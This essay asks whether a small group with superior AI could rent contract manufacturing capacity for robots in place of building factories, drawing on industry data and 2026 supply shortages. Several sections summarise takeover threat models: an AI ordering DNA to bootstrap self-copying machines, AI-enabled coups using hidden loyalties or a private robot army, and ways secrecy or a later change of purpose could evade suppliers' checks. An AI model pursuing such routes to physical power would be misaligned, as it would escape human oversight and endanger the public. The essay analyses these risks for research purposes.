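# Renting Manufacturing Capacity Instead of Building Factories: Could a Small Group with an AI Advantage Do It?

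## How factories make things for other firms

In contract manufacturing, one firm makes goods to another firm's design. The customer owns the design and usually the brand. The supplier owns the factory, employs the workers and charges for what it delivers. The arrangement is common, and it is very large in electronics. Most people who own a phone or a laptop have one made by a company whose name they would not recognise. The customer rents capacity, meaning that another firm's workers and machines produce goods to its order.

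Contract manufacturing matters to AI risk because a few people with sole use of AI far more capable than anyone else's might use it to avoid building their own factories. They could perhaps design machines and chips quickly, but someone would still have to make them. How much work they would save by ordering from existing factories depends on what suppliers do with an order and what they expect the customer to provide.

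### Four kinds of supplier

Contract manufacturers in electronics, also called electronics manufacturing services (EMS) providers, solder components onto circuit boards, build the boards into finished products, and test and ship them. Batches range from a few dozen control boards for a laboratory instrument to millions of phones. Original design manufacturers (ODMs) do much the same work but also design the products, which other firms sell under their own names. Industry figures often count EMS providers and ODMs together. The trade publication EMSNOW and the research firm in4ma found 120 such companies with revenue above $120 million a year. Their combined revenue was $818.1 billion in 2025, almost 23% more than in 2024, and four of them (Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn) account for nearly 57% of world production.

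Evertiq's *Only one European company in global EMS Top 30* (2026) reports the same researchers' estimate that the industry has about 7,600 firms and 2.4 million workers, and that the top 100 firms take around 84% of the revenue. On those figures, the other 7,500 average some $21 million a year each, so the typical contract manufacturer is a modest local company, unlike Foxconn. Lincoln International's *Q3 2025 EMS Quarterly Review*, which uses a narrower definition of the industry, breaks down 2024 revenue by the type of product made. Communications equipment accounts for 38%, computers for 21.5% and consumer goods for 16%. Industrial, medical and car electronics make up most of the rest. Defence accounts for less than 2%, even when combined with a residual "other" category.

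Revenue overstates how much factory work contract manufacturers do. When a manufacturer buys the chips that go into a server, its revenue from that server includes the price of the chips. EMSNOW notes that Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn have become the main buyers of memory chips, so a good part of the $818 billion is the cost of other companies' components.

A machine shop cuts metal or plastic parts to a customer's drawing, using lathes, mills and grinding machines. The official North American industry code, reproduced in Ask Kodiak's *Machine Shops*, describes work done "on a job or order basis", generally in low volumes. The customers are mostly other manufacturers. The United States has 17,100 of these shops, according to Vertical IQ's *Machine Shops*, and no large company dominates the trade. They employed 267,600 people in 2024, or about 16 per shop, according to the Bureau of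 Labor Statistics' *Employment for Manufacturing* (2025). Vernon's *Manufacturing and the US Economy*, an essay on why small production runs cost so much, says many makers of low-volume parts work in "glorified sheds" and depend on a handful of clients.

The word "foundry" covers two trades with little in common. A chip foundry makes chips that other firms design. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that pioneered the business in 1987, promised from the start never to sell chips of its own, so that customers could hand over their designs without helping a competitor. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, and its plants had capacity for more than 17 million wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made. TSMC estimates the foundry market at $305 billion and its own share at 40%. Its broad definition of that market includes packaging, testing and mask-making, as well as firms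 that make chips of their own design, except memory makers.

A metal foundry pours molten metal into a mould of sand, metal or ceramic (US Department of Energy, 2022). The industry also includes die casters. Depending on the mould, a foundry may make a single large casting or a long run of small ones. The American Foundry Society's mid-year forecast, *AFS Projects 8 Percent Casting Sales Growth For 2026* (2026), puts industry revenue at about $53.7 billion in 2025. About 90% of durable goods contain castings, according to the society's *Industry Statistics*, so nearly everyone who builds hardware is a customer.

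An on-demand platform is a website that prices an uploaded design and then either makes the part or passes the job to a network of shops. SendCutSend, which cuts and bends sheet metal itself, has about 350 employees and more than $100 million in annual sales, by Vernon's account. Its early customers were people modifying their cars. Xometry, which runs a marketplace of outside shops, reported marketplace revenue of $630 million for 2025 and had 81,821 active buyers at the end of that year, according to *3D Printing Financials*. Its total revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $252 million, up 40% in a year (Byerly, 2026, *What Xometry (XMTR) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). Platforms are the easiest way to rent manufacturing capacity, but they are still very small. At its third-quarter rate, Xometry takes in about $1 billion a year, roughly one eight-hundredth of what the 120 big electronics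 manufacturers take in.

### One order from drawing to delivery

A firm that wants 20,000 handheld barcode scanners, each with a circuit board, a battery and a plastic case, starts by preparing a design package. This contains computer models of the case, layout files for the board, a parts list with the manufacturer's part number for every component, and instructions for assembly and testing, including the pass/fail limits. A bracket from a machine shop requires much less, perhaps one model file and a drawing that states the material and the tolerances (how far each dimension may vary). A chip requires more than the scanner does, and the customer has to follow the foundry's design rules for a given production process. TSMC supplies simulation models and design guidelines for this purpose.

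The customer then asks several suppliers for a quotation. On large programmes, the buyer inspects the supplier at length. *EMS Manufacturing industry faces eroding differentiation and rising customer acquisition costs*, a consultant's account of the trade by Zetter, lists formal requests for proposals and quotes, technical and compliance audits, and assessments of geopolitical and supply-chain risk. In a small machine shop, someone reads the drawing, works out the cuts and types up a price. Vernon argues that this office work, together with programming and billing, adds hundreds or thousands of dollars to an order and makes up most of the cost of a small one; in a steel part from a short run, the steel is only a few percent of the cost. On-demand platforms quote with software, which returns a yes or no, a price and a delivery date for each uploaded design.

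Before either side commits, the supplier's engineers check whether they can make the design as drawn. The case may have a wall that would stick in the mould, or two components may sit too close together for the machine that places them. Often a tolerance is tighter than the part requires, which adds cost. The supplier sends back a list of proposed changes, which the customer accepts or disputes. A platform's software does a narrower version of this check for the processes it covers. Xometry now lets buyers of machined parts specify the machining approach and choose looser tolerances where precision matters less.

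Meanwhile the supplier decides whether to accept the customer. It weighs the commercial risk, because a factory that buys parts for an unknown firm is in effect lending it money. It also considers whether export controls or licensing rules apply to the goods or the buyer. If both sides agree, they sign a contract that settles price, payment, liability for defects, and ownership of the design and the tooling.

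The contract also specifies who buys the components. In a "turnkey" order, the contract manufacturer buys everything on the parts list and bills the customer for it. In a "consigned" order, the customer buys the parts and sends them to the factory. Mixed orders are common. In these, the customer buys the few scarce or expensive parts and the manufacturer buys the rest, such as resistors and screws.

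Tooling comes next. It consists of the moulds, dies, fixtures and test equipment used for only one product. The scanner needs a steel mould for its case, a stencil for applying solder paste to the board, and a test stand to check whether each scanner works. For a chip, the tooling is a set of photomasks, plates that carry the circuit pattern layer by layer. The customer normally pays for tooling through a one-off charge called non-recurring engineering (NRE), which also covers programming and set-up. Customers often own the tools they have paid for, though these stay in the supplier's building.

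One-off charges explain most of the economics of quantity. If F is the one-off cost, v the cost of making one more unit and n the number of units, then

cost per unit = F/n + v

If F were $60,000 and v were $40 (invented figures), each scanner would cost $640 in a run of 100 and $43 in a run of 20,000. Suppliers set minimum quantities because they earn nothing from a line while changing it over to a new product, and a short run may not make up for the lost income. Component sellers also set minimums, because many small parts are sold by the reel. Vernon puts the traditional break-even for moulds and dies at hundreds of thousands of parts. The platforms keep F low by mostly avoiding such tools. For example, a laser and a bending machine can replace a stamping die, and they need only a new program for each new part.

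Once the tools are ready, the factory makes a first sample. In a first-article inspection, technicians measure the part against every dimension on the drawing. For electronics, they also check that the right components are in the right places and that the unit works. The customer then approves the sample or sends it back. Fixing a fault at this stage can require recutting a mould.

A good sample shows only that the factory can make one scanner. The factory then does a pilot run of perhaps a few hundred, using the real line and regular workers at close to the intended speed, to find out what goes wrong with repetition. A connector that one technician fitted with care may crack one time in thirty when people fit it all day. The main measure is yield, the share of units that pass. During the ramp that follows, the line builds up to its planned rate and quality. Even Apple, one of the most experienced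 customers of outside factories, warns in its *Form 10-K* (2025), an annual filing with the US securities regulator, that parts based on new technology may be in short supply until suppliers' yields mature or their capacity grows.

Finally, the factory tests, packs and ships the goods, usually in instalments on a schedule. A repeat order skips most of the earlier steps because the tools already exist and the workers know the product. Simple parts skip many of those steps even on the first order. A bracket, for example, goes from quotation to cutting to inspection, with no need to make a mould or increase production gradually.

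### Large companies that rent

Some of the most valuable companies in the world work this way. NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips that train and run AI, is "fabless", meaning it owns no chip factories. The *Business* chapter of its fiscal 2026 annual report names outside suppliers for every phase of production. TSMC and Samsung make the wafers; SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory; and Foxconn, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products. NVIDIA has roughly 42,000 employees, of whom 31,000 work in research and development and the rest in sales, marketing, operations and administration.

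Design and production are also separate in the phone industry. Apple designs nearly everything about its products, including the operating system, and relies on partners, mostly in Asia, for the final assembly of substantially all its hardware. In September 2025, it had $56.2 billion of manufacturing purchase obligations, nearly all payable within twelve months.

Renting factory capacity is common but not universal. Samsung, Sony and Canon make most of their own electronics, which is why EMSNOW left them off its list. Nobody has a firm figure for the share of electronics production that goes to outside factories, but Eric Miscoll, EMSNOW's publisher, told Stoten in *The Global 100* that estimates range from 40 to 50 percent. Only two new companies entered the top 100 in the latest year, so a firm new to renting capacity would deal with much the same large suppliers as everyone else.

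NVIDIA and Apple still do a great deal of production work themselves, rather than just sending files to their suppliers. NVIDIA counts quality assurance among its own tasks, and large customers commonly post engineers at the supplier's plant through the pilot run and the ramp to decide on the spot whether to change the design or the process. Both companies also buy parts. NVIDIA's suppliers procure most raw materials, but NVIDIA may buy memory, substrates (the bases on which chips sit) and other components directly. Apple buys components and resells them to its assemblers, which is the main reason its manufacturing vendors owed it $33.2 billion in September 2025.

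Apple had another $14.8 billion of purchase obligations at that date, including binding commitments to buy capital assets for making its products. A company can therefore rent the building and the workforce and still own many of the machines. Apple and NVIDIA are good evidence that a designer can reach very large volumes through other firms' factories, but weaker evidence that a small organisation can, because Apple employs about 166,000 people and both companies have spent years working with their suppliers.

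The customer also bears much of the risk of misjudging demand. Factories buy materials and reserve lines months before delivery, so they ask large customers for forecasts and, when capacity is tight, for firmer commitments. NVIDIA may place non-cancellable orders earlier than its usual lead times require, and may pay premiums or deposits to secure supply. In April 2025 the US government told the company that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. Demand for the chip fell, and NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchases it had already committed to.

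## The argument that orders could replace construction

NVIDIA and Apple rent factories to make products they can sell. Writers on AI risk worry about a customer that wants hardware for its own use, before anyone can object. The idea that such a customer could get what it needs by placing orders is nearly twenty years old and began with biology.

### An order for DNA

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, considered how an AI with no body could quickly gain power over the physical world. The AI in his example learns to design proteins that do particular jobs. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, then pays or tricks someone so that they combine the deliveries. This produces a crude molecular machine that takes instructions, which the AI uses to build better machines until it has ones that copy themselves. Yudkowsky imagined that this might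 take about a week. He offered the story only as an illustration, and supposed he might come up with something better if he had thousands of years to think.

Critics reply that anyone ordering protein by post can get only a tiny amount in a few days, while an AI trying to compete with armies would need a great deal of whatever it is making. Larger operations need laboratory space, equipment, permits and probably lawyers, all of which take time. The critics think these obstacles can be overcome, but not in days. They also cite the slow development of complex hardware such as the F-35 fighter, which took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale, partly because engineers learn much of what they need only by doing the work.

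Yudkowsky's defenders answer that the size of the first parcel hardly matters if its contents can copy themselves. Anything that doubles daily grows about a millionfold in twenty days. So the dispute is mostly about whether a self-copying machine is possible and whether the first deliveries would be enough to make one.

An industrial version of Yudkowsky's scenario is easier to believe, because factories already make complicated machines to order. But without self-copying machines that can multiply from a parcel, quantity becomes a central difficulty, since a customer who wants a million robots has to get a million made.

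### Building a force in private

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the AI strategy research institute Forethought, describes how a few people might turn an AI advantage into physical force. In most of the routes it describes, someone takes control of AI systems that a country's military has already deployed, by hacking them, giving them a hidden loyalty or putting them under one person's command. The remaining route is to build a separate force, which doesn't require the military to have deployed AI already.

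Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that nobody could quietly build a private army today, because it would take many people a long time and the authorities would notice and stop it. With AI, one project might do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and if machines also did the manufacturing, there would be no workers to tell anyone. An executive might not need to hide at first. In their illustrative scenario, a company raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones.

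In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson outlines a smaller version, in which a head of state sets up a group of automated factories, perhaps as part of a military research project, and quickly makes autonomous weapons. He calls it "basically unclear" whether exclusive access to AI would be enough for this kind of coup. It depends on how much an extremely capable AI could do with fairly little physical infrastructure.

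In both versions the plotters own their factories. Renting would save them the time needed for construction, but it would involve a manufacturer's workers. Going by the industry's totals, the average contract manufacturer employs about 300 people, and its engineers review a customer's drawings before production starts. The secrecy in Forethought's scenario comes largely from not involving such people, so renting would remove part of what makes the scenario alarming.

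### Rent or build

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Davidson and Hadshar, compares the costs of renting and building. It examines how fast robots could double in number once AI can control them as well as people control their own bodies. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do about $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

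Davidson and Hadshar then point out a flaw in this sum. The $100,000 includes only a small charge for the factory, in effect rent. That is the right charge while existing plants have room, but growth at scale requires new plants, and then someone has to pay for them up front. If owners normally spread the cost of a factory over A years, and output has to double in D years, the factory's share of the robot's cost rises by a factor of about

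A/D

With A at ten years and D at one, the factor is ten. Suppose the factory accounts for $5,000 (an invented figure) of the robot's $100,000 cost. That share would rise to $50,000, and the robot would cost $145,000. Building the factory quickly would add more, because a new factory now takes one to two years to build, and building one in weeks would be very expensive, if it is possible at all.

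Davidson and Hadshar think both penalties become bearable at a doubling time of around two years. Replacing salaried engineers and managers with cheap AI labour might then halve that time. They also expect owners to convert existing plants to robot production early on, which would delay the need for new ones. Their overall estimate is about a year in one part of the note and a few years in another, which suggests how rough it is.

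Their remark about rent supports the case for placing orders, but only while suitable spare capacity lasts. Rented capacity is cheap because another firm has already built it and spreads the cost over many customers and years. Once a group has used up that spare capacity, the supplier has to build more to fill the next order, and its price will reflect the cost of building.

### Ten thousand robots, then a million

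Suppose that a small group with far better AI than anyone else (an AI-advantaged group) has designed a full-sized humanoid robot and wants 10,000 of them within a year, then a million. Humanoids are a sensible choice. Most physical equipment is made for human workers, so Forethought's note predicts that many of the first machines to replace those workers will be human-shaped. Humanoids are also legal to make, and they would require work from every kind of supplier, including makers of machined joints, cast frames, chips and circuit boards.

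By late 2026, making 10,000 robots was no longer extraordinary. Jungco (2026), in *AGIBOT Rolls Out 15,000th Robot, Reaching Historic Milestone*, reported that the robot maker AGIBOT had passed 15,000 in June. The Chinese company PrimeBOT finished its 10,000th consumer robot in November, two weeks after its 5,000th, according to Zhang (2026), in *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. Consumer robots may be much simpler than a machine meant to replace a factory worker. A closer match is the plant described in TechRadar's *UBTech reveals world-first robot factory*, where the Chinese company UBTech plans to make 10,000 humanoids a year at a rate of one every ten minutes. At that rate, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or about 210 eight-hour shifts.

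Making a million humanoids in a year would be much harder. Factories would have to finish one every 32 seconds, day and night, which would take a hundred plants with UBTech's planned output. Manufacturers worldwide had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids when Davidson and Hadshar wrote their note in May 2025. They put the cost of a commercial humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000, so the first 10,000 would cost $300 million to $1.5 billion. A million would cost $30 billion to $150 billion at the same price, though the price would probably fall a lot. Even $30 billion is more than half of Apple's manufacturing purchase obligations in September 2025.

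The group could instead buy robots that are already on sale. UBTech took more than 13,300 advance orders for one consumer series, at prices from 120,000 to 990,000 yuan (very roughly $17,000 to $140,000), according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Humanoid Robot Boom Moves to Mass Production* (2026). A buyer of finished goods doesn't pay for tooling or wait for production to ramp up, but it has to accept the seller's design, and its rivals can buy the same machine. If the group's advantage lay entirely in the software that controls a robot, that might be good enough, provided the seller let customers install their own. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, writes that the industry's next test is whether humanoids can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify making so many. An AI-advantaged group might pass that test with better software, better hardware or both, but only better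 hardware would give it a reason to order its own design. The group might also struggle to buy enough robots, since UBTech sold only 1,079 full-sized humanoids in 2025.

The group could also buy a factory. It would then decide what the machines made, and its work would not be delayed by other customers' orders. But it would have to keep the existing workers or hire new ones, take over the supply contracts and convert the production lines to its own product.

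Renting lies between the two, with another firm's machines making the customer's design. The same robot could contain a motor bought from a catalogue, which is a finished good, and one that a supplier winds to the group's drawing, which uses rented capacity. Tesla has very large factories of its own but still goes to other firms for some of the difficult parts. Citing a report from Taiwan, Zafar (2026) writes in *Tesla's Optimus Humanoid Robot Mass Production Nears* that Taiwanese suppliers are to provide joint modules and harmonic reducers (compact gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement), with production of the robots expected in California and Texas.

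None of these choices would free the group from human labour. In the Asterisk interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes "self-sufficient AI", which would have factories, mines, chip plants and robots to run them, and could keep growing if every human died. A group that rents manufacturing capacity is close to the opposite extreme, since it needs thousands of people at other firms to keep working.

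### When a contract is enough

Economists have studied a commercial version of this choice for decades. *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (Teece, 1986) tries to explain why firms that invent things often see others take the profit. Teece's answer centers on complementary assets, his term for the manufacturing, distribution and servicing that an innovator needs before its know-how can earn anything.

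One of his examples is the CAT scanner, which the British firm EMI developed and began selling in the United States in 1973. Within six years EMI had lost its lead, and by the eighth it had left the business. The scanner was far more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so customers needed a lot of training and servicing, which General Electric and Technicare could provide but EMI could not. EMI had a working product and early sales, but it failed for lack of this support rather than for lack of a factory.

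In a revised version of the paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece sorts complementary assets by how closely they are tied to the innovation. Generic assets are general-purpose. For example, a running-shoe factory can make almost any running shoe, and only the sole moulds are specific to one design. With specialised assets, either the innovation depends on the asset or the asset depends on the innovation, but not both. With cospecialised assets, the innovation and the asset depend on each other. Mazda's rotary engine needed its own repair shops, and the shops would have had little to do without the engine.

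Teece thinks a contract is likely to be the best choice when the innovation is hard to copy and the assets are in competitive supply. Patents, secrecy or the nature of the technology can make an innovation hard to copy. Competitive supply means there is enough capacity and a choice of sources, so an innovator can switch suppliers if one lets it down.

Contracts work less well for specialised assets. The supplier must spend money it will lose if the innovation fails or the customer leaves, so it may refuse unless the customer shares the risk. Canon agreed to help develop Apple's LaserWriter printer only after Apple had contracted to pay for a certain number of copier engines. The innovator also runs a risk, because a supplier that learns the technology may start to compete. If copying is easy and a specialised asset is critical, Teece recommends owning it, or taking a minority stake if cash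 is short. He also warns that a firm that buys assets it could have rented ties up money for little benefit, while one that rents what it should have built may teach another firm to imitate it.

Teece's theory suggests that renting would work better for making the first 10,000 robots than for making a million. He observes that firms use general-purpose equipment while volumes are low and designs are still changing, then buy specialised tooling when they move to mass production. Many shops could machine the joints for 10,000 robots on equipment they already have. But a plant sized to make gears for a million robots of one design would be a specialised asset, and its owner would want firm promises before building it.

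Some inputs lack competitive supply even in small numbers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, measures market concentration at each layer of the AI industry and finds that it rises at every step from models back to minerals. Leading-edge lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, has the maximum score on the study's index. A robot needs far less advanced silicon than a data centre, but its main processor might still come from one of a few plants.

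Teece's theory is about an innovator trying to make a profit, so it needs some adjustment for a group with an AI advantage. A group that expects to have a better robot in six months may not care much if a supplier copies the present one, and the copy would lack any control software the group had kept to itself. Delay would hurt the group more than it hurts an ordinary firm. Teece allows that an innovator may not have time to build or buy what it would ideally own. He also notes that an innovator may be able to buy up capacity before it announces the innovation, while the price is still low, which favours a group that knows what is about to become scarce.

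### Five premises

Set out in full, the argument that orders could replace construction has five premises:

1. Capacity: enough suitable capacity exists, and the group can get it.
2. Time: the orders arrive sooner than the group could build a factory.
3. Acceptance: suppliers take the group on as a customer.
4. Secrecy: the orders do not give away the design or its purpose.
5. Control: the group keeps control of supply after it has ordered.

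If all five hold, a few people with excellent designs and enough money could get hardware at scale without building anything.

The capacity premise has to hold for every component, because the scarcest part limits how many finished products the group can get. For example, 10,000 robots can't be completed without wrist gears. The time premise requires only that ordering be faster than building, so an order that takes a year may still be quick enough. The control premise can fail long after the others have been met, for instance if a supplier that the group can no longer replace raises its price.

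An open and legal programme needs capacity, time, acceptance and control. It can publish its accounts and tell suppliers what the robots are for, so acceptance depends mostly on credit and ordinary legal checks, though it isn't guaranteed. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that companies at bottlenecks in the chip supply chain can ration scarce capacity or turn customers away, and that governments can restrict exports of advanced processors and equipment. Like any hardware company, the programme would want to keep its design confidential, but it would continue with a smaller lead if the design leaked.

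The group needs to hide what the hardware is for only if the programme is secret. In that case, a single supplier who worked out the purpose and told the authorities could end the programme. Secrecy also weakens the other premises, because suppliers give less credit, and less priority when parts are short, to a customer that won't explain its business. Such a customer can hardly sue a supplier for late delivery if the court papers would reveal the project.

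A group could also run a programme openly for years and then change its purpose. The company in Forethought's scenario did not need secrecy while it built its factories and robots. If a group ordered a million robots for warehouse work, the suppliers could check every drawing and interview every director without finding anything wrong, because there might be nothing to find until the group gave the robots different instructions. The report recommends that no private actor should pursue powerful AI-enabled weapons research without substantial government oversight. That rule could cover the drones, but it would not obviously apply to the robots that made them.

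## Is there enough capacity to rent?

Most industries have idle machines at any given time. The Federal Reserve defines a plant's capacity as the most it could keep producing on a realistic work schedule, assuming it can get enough materials. By that measure, American manufacturers used roughly three-quarters of their capacity in 2025. Not all of the other quarter could be rented, because some machines are idle for lack of workers to run them, and in 2026 much of the electronics industry couldn't get enough materials.

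### What a new customer can get

Installed capacity is what a supplier's existing machines could make in a year with enough workers and materials. Spare capacity is the part that the supplier hasn't promised to anyone and could start using now. Divertible capacity is being used for other customers' orders, but the supplier could switch it to a new customer for a high enough price. A machining centre that cuts pump housings this week could cut robot joints next week, so most of its time is divertible. A chip plant that has sold its output three years ahead could divert some of it only by breaking promises to much larger customers.

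A new customer can draw on spare and divertible capacity, up to the limit set by its scarcest part. If a_i is the number of units of component i that the group can get in a year, and r_i is the number that each robot needs, then the most robots it can finish is

N = min (a_i / r_i)

where the minimum runs over all the components. Suppose the group can get 60,000 gearboxes and 20,000 control boards, and each robot needs six gearboxes and four boards (invented figures). It has gearboxes for 10,000 robots but boards for only 5,000, so it finishes 5,000 and has 30,000 gearboxes left over.

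When orders exceed output, suppliers raise prices, but they also ration what they have, which the trade calls allocation. Circuit boards show how this works. Contract manufacturers usually buy bare boards from specialist makers, which in turn buy laminate, a resin-soaked glass cloth covered with copper foil. Goh (2026), in *Global PCB material supply tightening*, describes laminate makers capping each customer's purchases based on what it bought in previous years. The caps are meant to give every customer a share, but nearly all of them now want more than they bought last year. Goh is chief operating officer of Confidee, a Norwegian board supplier that benefits when customers order early, but other firms in the trade also describe quotas.

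A firm with no purchasing history would have no share under such a rule. It could get laminate indirectly by ordering from a board maker that has a share, but it would have to persuade the board maker to use scarce material on a stranger's boards instead of a regular customer's. Being willing to pay more helps. Evertiq's *PCB material shortage spreads to standard FR-4 as structural shift deepens* reports that by August some laminate suppliers were confirming prices only on delivery, and a board maker that refused the increase lost its allocation to the next buyer in line. A robot maker could tolerate large price increases. If the bare boards cost $500 in a $50,000 robot (again, invented figures), tripling their price would add 2% to the cost of the robot.

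Governments may also ration supply. The Global Electronics Association, an industry body, wants them to use priority allocation so that suppliers fill defence, aerospace, medical and critical infrastructure orders first. A private robot programme would have to wait behind those orders unless it could show that it belonged in one of those categories.

### Circuit boards from March to November 2026

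*Global shortage of glass fiber cloth continues* (Goh, 2026) reported that in March the lead time for standard laminate (FR-4) rose from 3 days to about 4 weeks. Advanced laminates took up to 140 days. Many board factories had backlogs of three to four months but still accepted orders and could sometimes rush one. The German board maker ILFA gave almost identical figures in Evertiq's *PCB lead times extend* (2026), but the two accounts may well rest on the same suppliers' notices, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. DIGITIMES's *PCB material shortages intensify as CCL lead times hit 6 months* gave a longer wait for laminate and reported a quota system.

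Finished boards were also arriving later. In March, a Broadcom executive said that lead times for boards used in optical transceivers, which link servers by fibre, had grown from about six weeks to six months, according to The Star's *Broadcom flags supply constraints, says TSMC capacity a bottleneck* (2026). In June, Wang's *AI demand strains PCB supply chains, lead times stretch past 20 weeks* (2026) described shortages spreading to passive components, the cheap resistors and capacitors that every circuit needs. In July, a large Chinese maker of boards for AI told its customers that it could not deliver orders placed after 10 July until at least 2028, a wait of nearly 18 months, according to Didrik Bech, a member of Confidee's board, in Evertiq's *AI data centres are consuming PCBs* (2026).

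The longest reported wait for circuit boards is 30 months, a figure that appeared in headlines at the end of October, including that of Tom's Hardware's *AI demand triggers massive PCB shortage for PC makers*. TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards* traces it to one unnamed board maker, which told Nikkei Asia that some of its orders would take that long. Another board maker told Nikkei that it would take until late 2028, about two years, to fill an order placed now. S.C. Chien, chairman of the Taiwanese board maker Unimicron, had also cited 30 months a week earlier, but for certain kinds of production equipment.

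The industry-wide figures are lower. The Global Electronics Association issued an alert on 18 November, *Growing Shortages Across the PCB Supply Chain Threaten the Next Wave* (2026). Evertiq's *PCB shortage could rival 2021 chip crisis, industry association warns* (2026) reports the association's estimate of 16 to 20 weeks or more for boards with many layers. So the normal wait for a complicated board in late 2026 was four or five months, though some customers of some factories were told to expect about two years.

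AI servers account for most of the strain, partly because their boards use so much material. A typical board has about 12 layers, but boards for AI servers are moving to between 40 and 60, and each added layer takes more glass cloth, resin and copper. Bech estimates that an advanced board uses four times the raw material of a standard one. Advanced boards also earn the factory more, so laminate makers have moved capacity to the advanced grades and cut their output of FR-4. As a result, the shortage has spread to ordinary boards.

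Established customers have struggled too. HP and Dell were among the PC makers having trouble securing boards for 2027, according to TechRadar's account of the Nikkei report, even though they were selling fewer computers. In the third quarter of 2026, HP's shipments fell 30.9% from a year earlier and Dell's fell 25%, partly because distributors were still selling older stock. AI server makers seem to have taken the boards that weak PC sales might have freed up for other customers.

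Some of the scarcity may not be real. In the year to September, bookings for circuit boards rose 56.1% while shipments rose 13.3%. Worried customers may order early, or order the same boards from two factories and plan to cancel one order. Either practice makes demand look larger than it is. The association has asked manufacturers to avoid double-booking. It expects no meaningful relief before mid-2028, but acknowledges that demand could correct in 2027. Suppliers also benefit from talk of shortages, and Acer's Jason Chen has accused memory makers of exaggerating theirs to protect their margins.

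More factories alone won't solve the problem. Companies have invested at least $10 billion in new board plants in Southeast Asia over three years, and at least as much in China, but those plants need the same scarce materials as the old ones, including glass fabric. Bech counts only five to seven major glass fabric makers worldwide and doesn't expect them to add capacity before late 2027.

The group's robots would need relatively few boards. If each robot had 50 (an invented figure), 10,000 robots would need half a million. By Bech's rather high estimate, an AI server rack can contain up to 10,000 board assemblies, so the whole robot order would contain about as many boards as 50 racks, and most of the robots' boards would be smaller and simpler. A board manufacturer could fit the order in if it chose to, but the group has no claim on its production time or laminate.

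### Memory, processors and packaging

AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) reports that Samsung has sold its entire HBM supply for 2027 and that SK hynix regards its production through 2029 as effectively accounted for. SK hynix's total includes volumes still under negotiation, but its head of HBM sales told analysts that customers were asking for more than twice what the company could supply.

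A robot would probably manage with ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones and PCs, but buyers would still have to wait for it. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reports that SK hynix's DRAM is already committed over the same period as its HBM, and that Samsung and SK hynix together took about 64% of DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

Chip foundries are also short of their most advanced capacity. Broadcom called TSMC's capacity a bottleneck in March. Samsung's foundry, the obvious alternative, loses money and so might welcome new customers, but it was also running out of room by September, according to Hsiao (2026) in *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry*. Bill Chiu, who runs the Taiwanese chip-industry supplier Gudeng, said in June that the biggest constraint on leading-edge chipmakers was getting extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines,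 and that building plants was less of a problem (Huang, 2026, *Gudeng flags EUV supply constraints as advanced-chip expansion accelerates*).

A finished chip then needs packaging. Advanced packaging joins several chips, often a processor and its memory, on a substrate, which is a small and very fine circuit board. Substrates are scarce for much the same reason as ordinary boards. NVIDIA, AMD and the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) had substrate contracts running to 2028 and still feared they would run short, according to DIGITIMES's *載板長約鎖定至2028還不夠 客戶重啟「合資建廠」模式* (2026). By October NVIDIA and AMD had each invested in their suppliers' expansion, prioritizing substrates, packaging and testing, according to Wang's *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (2026). Unimicron's Chien warned that supplies of the insulating film for these substrates, of laminate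 and of one special kind of glass cloth could each fall about 20% short of demand in 2027.

A robot programme would also need little chipmaking capacity. Suppose a foundry gets 200 good robot processors from each wafer (an invented figure, but reasonable for a chip of moderate size). Ten thousand robots with one processor each would take 50 wafers, and a million would take 5,000. Even the million-robot order would be about 0.03% of TSMC's yearly capacity, though a larger share of its advanced lines. TSMC could easily fit in an order that small, but it could also easily turn it down. A group that also wanted its own AI data centres would need far more capacity and would compete for it directly with NVIDIA's customers.

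The group might avoid the longest waits by designing the robot around an older chip. An arm doesn't need a leading-edge processor to control its motors, and the most demanding computation could run on a server elsewhere. The robot would then depend on its connection to that server, which may be acceptable in a warehouse but not in many other places.

### AI companies at the front of the queue

However, if the AI-advantaged group consists of the leaders of an AI company, the shortage might be an advantage for them. AI companies are causing the shortage, and suppliers serve them first, so it holds back everyone else.

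For servers, the objection that capacity is scarce is mostly right. The research firm in4ma expected Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft to spend about $700–725 billion on capital projects in 2026. It also found that some board makers had told existing customers they would stop making standard boards to take AI server work. Its explanation was that "marginal capacity follows the money" (Evertiq, *AI infrastructure boom reshapes electronics supply chain, says in4ma*, 2026). AI customers are also asking board makers for three-year partnerships (Wang, *AI customers seek 3-year partnerships*, 2026), which would give them a claim on output that a newcomer can't easily buy.

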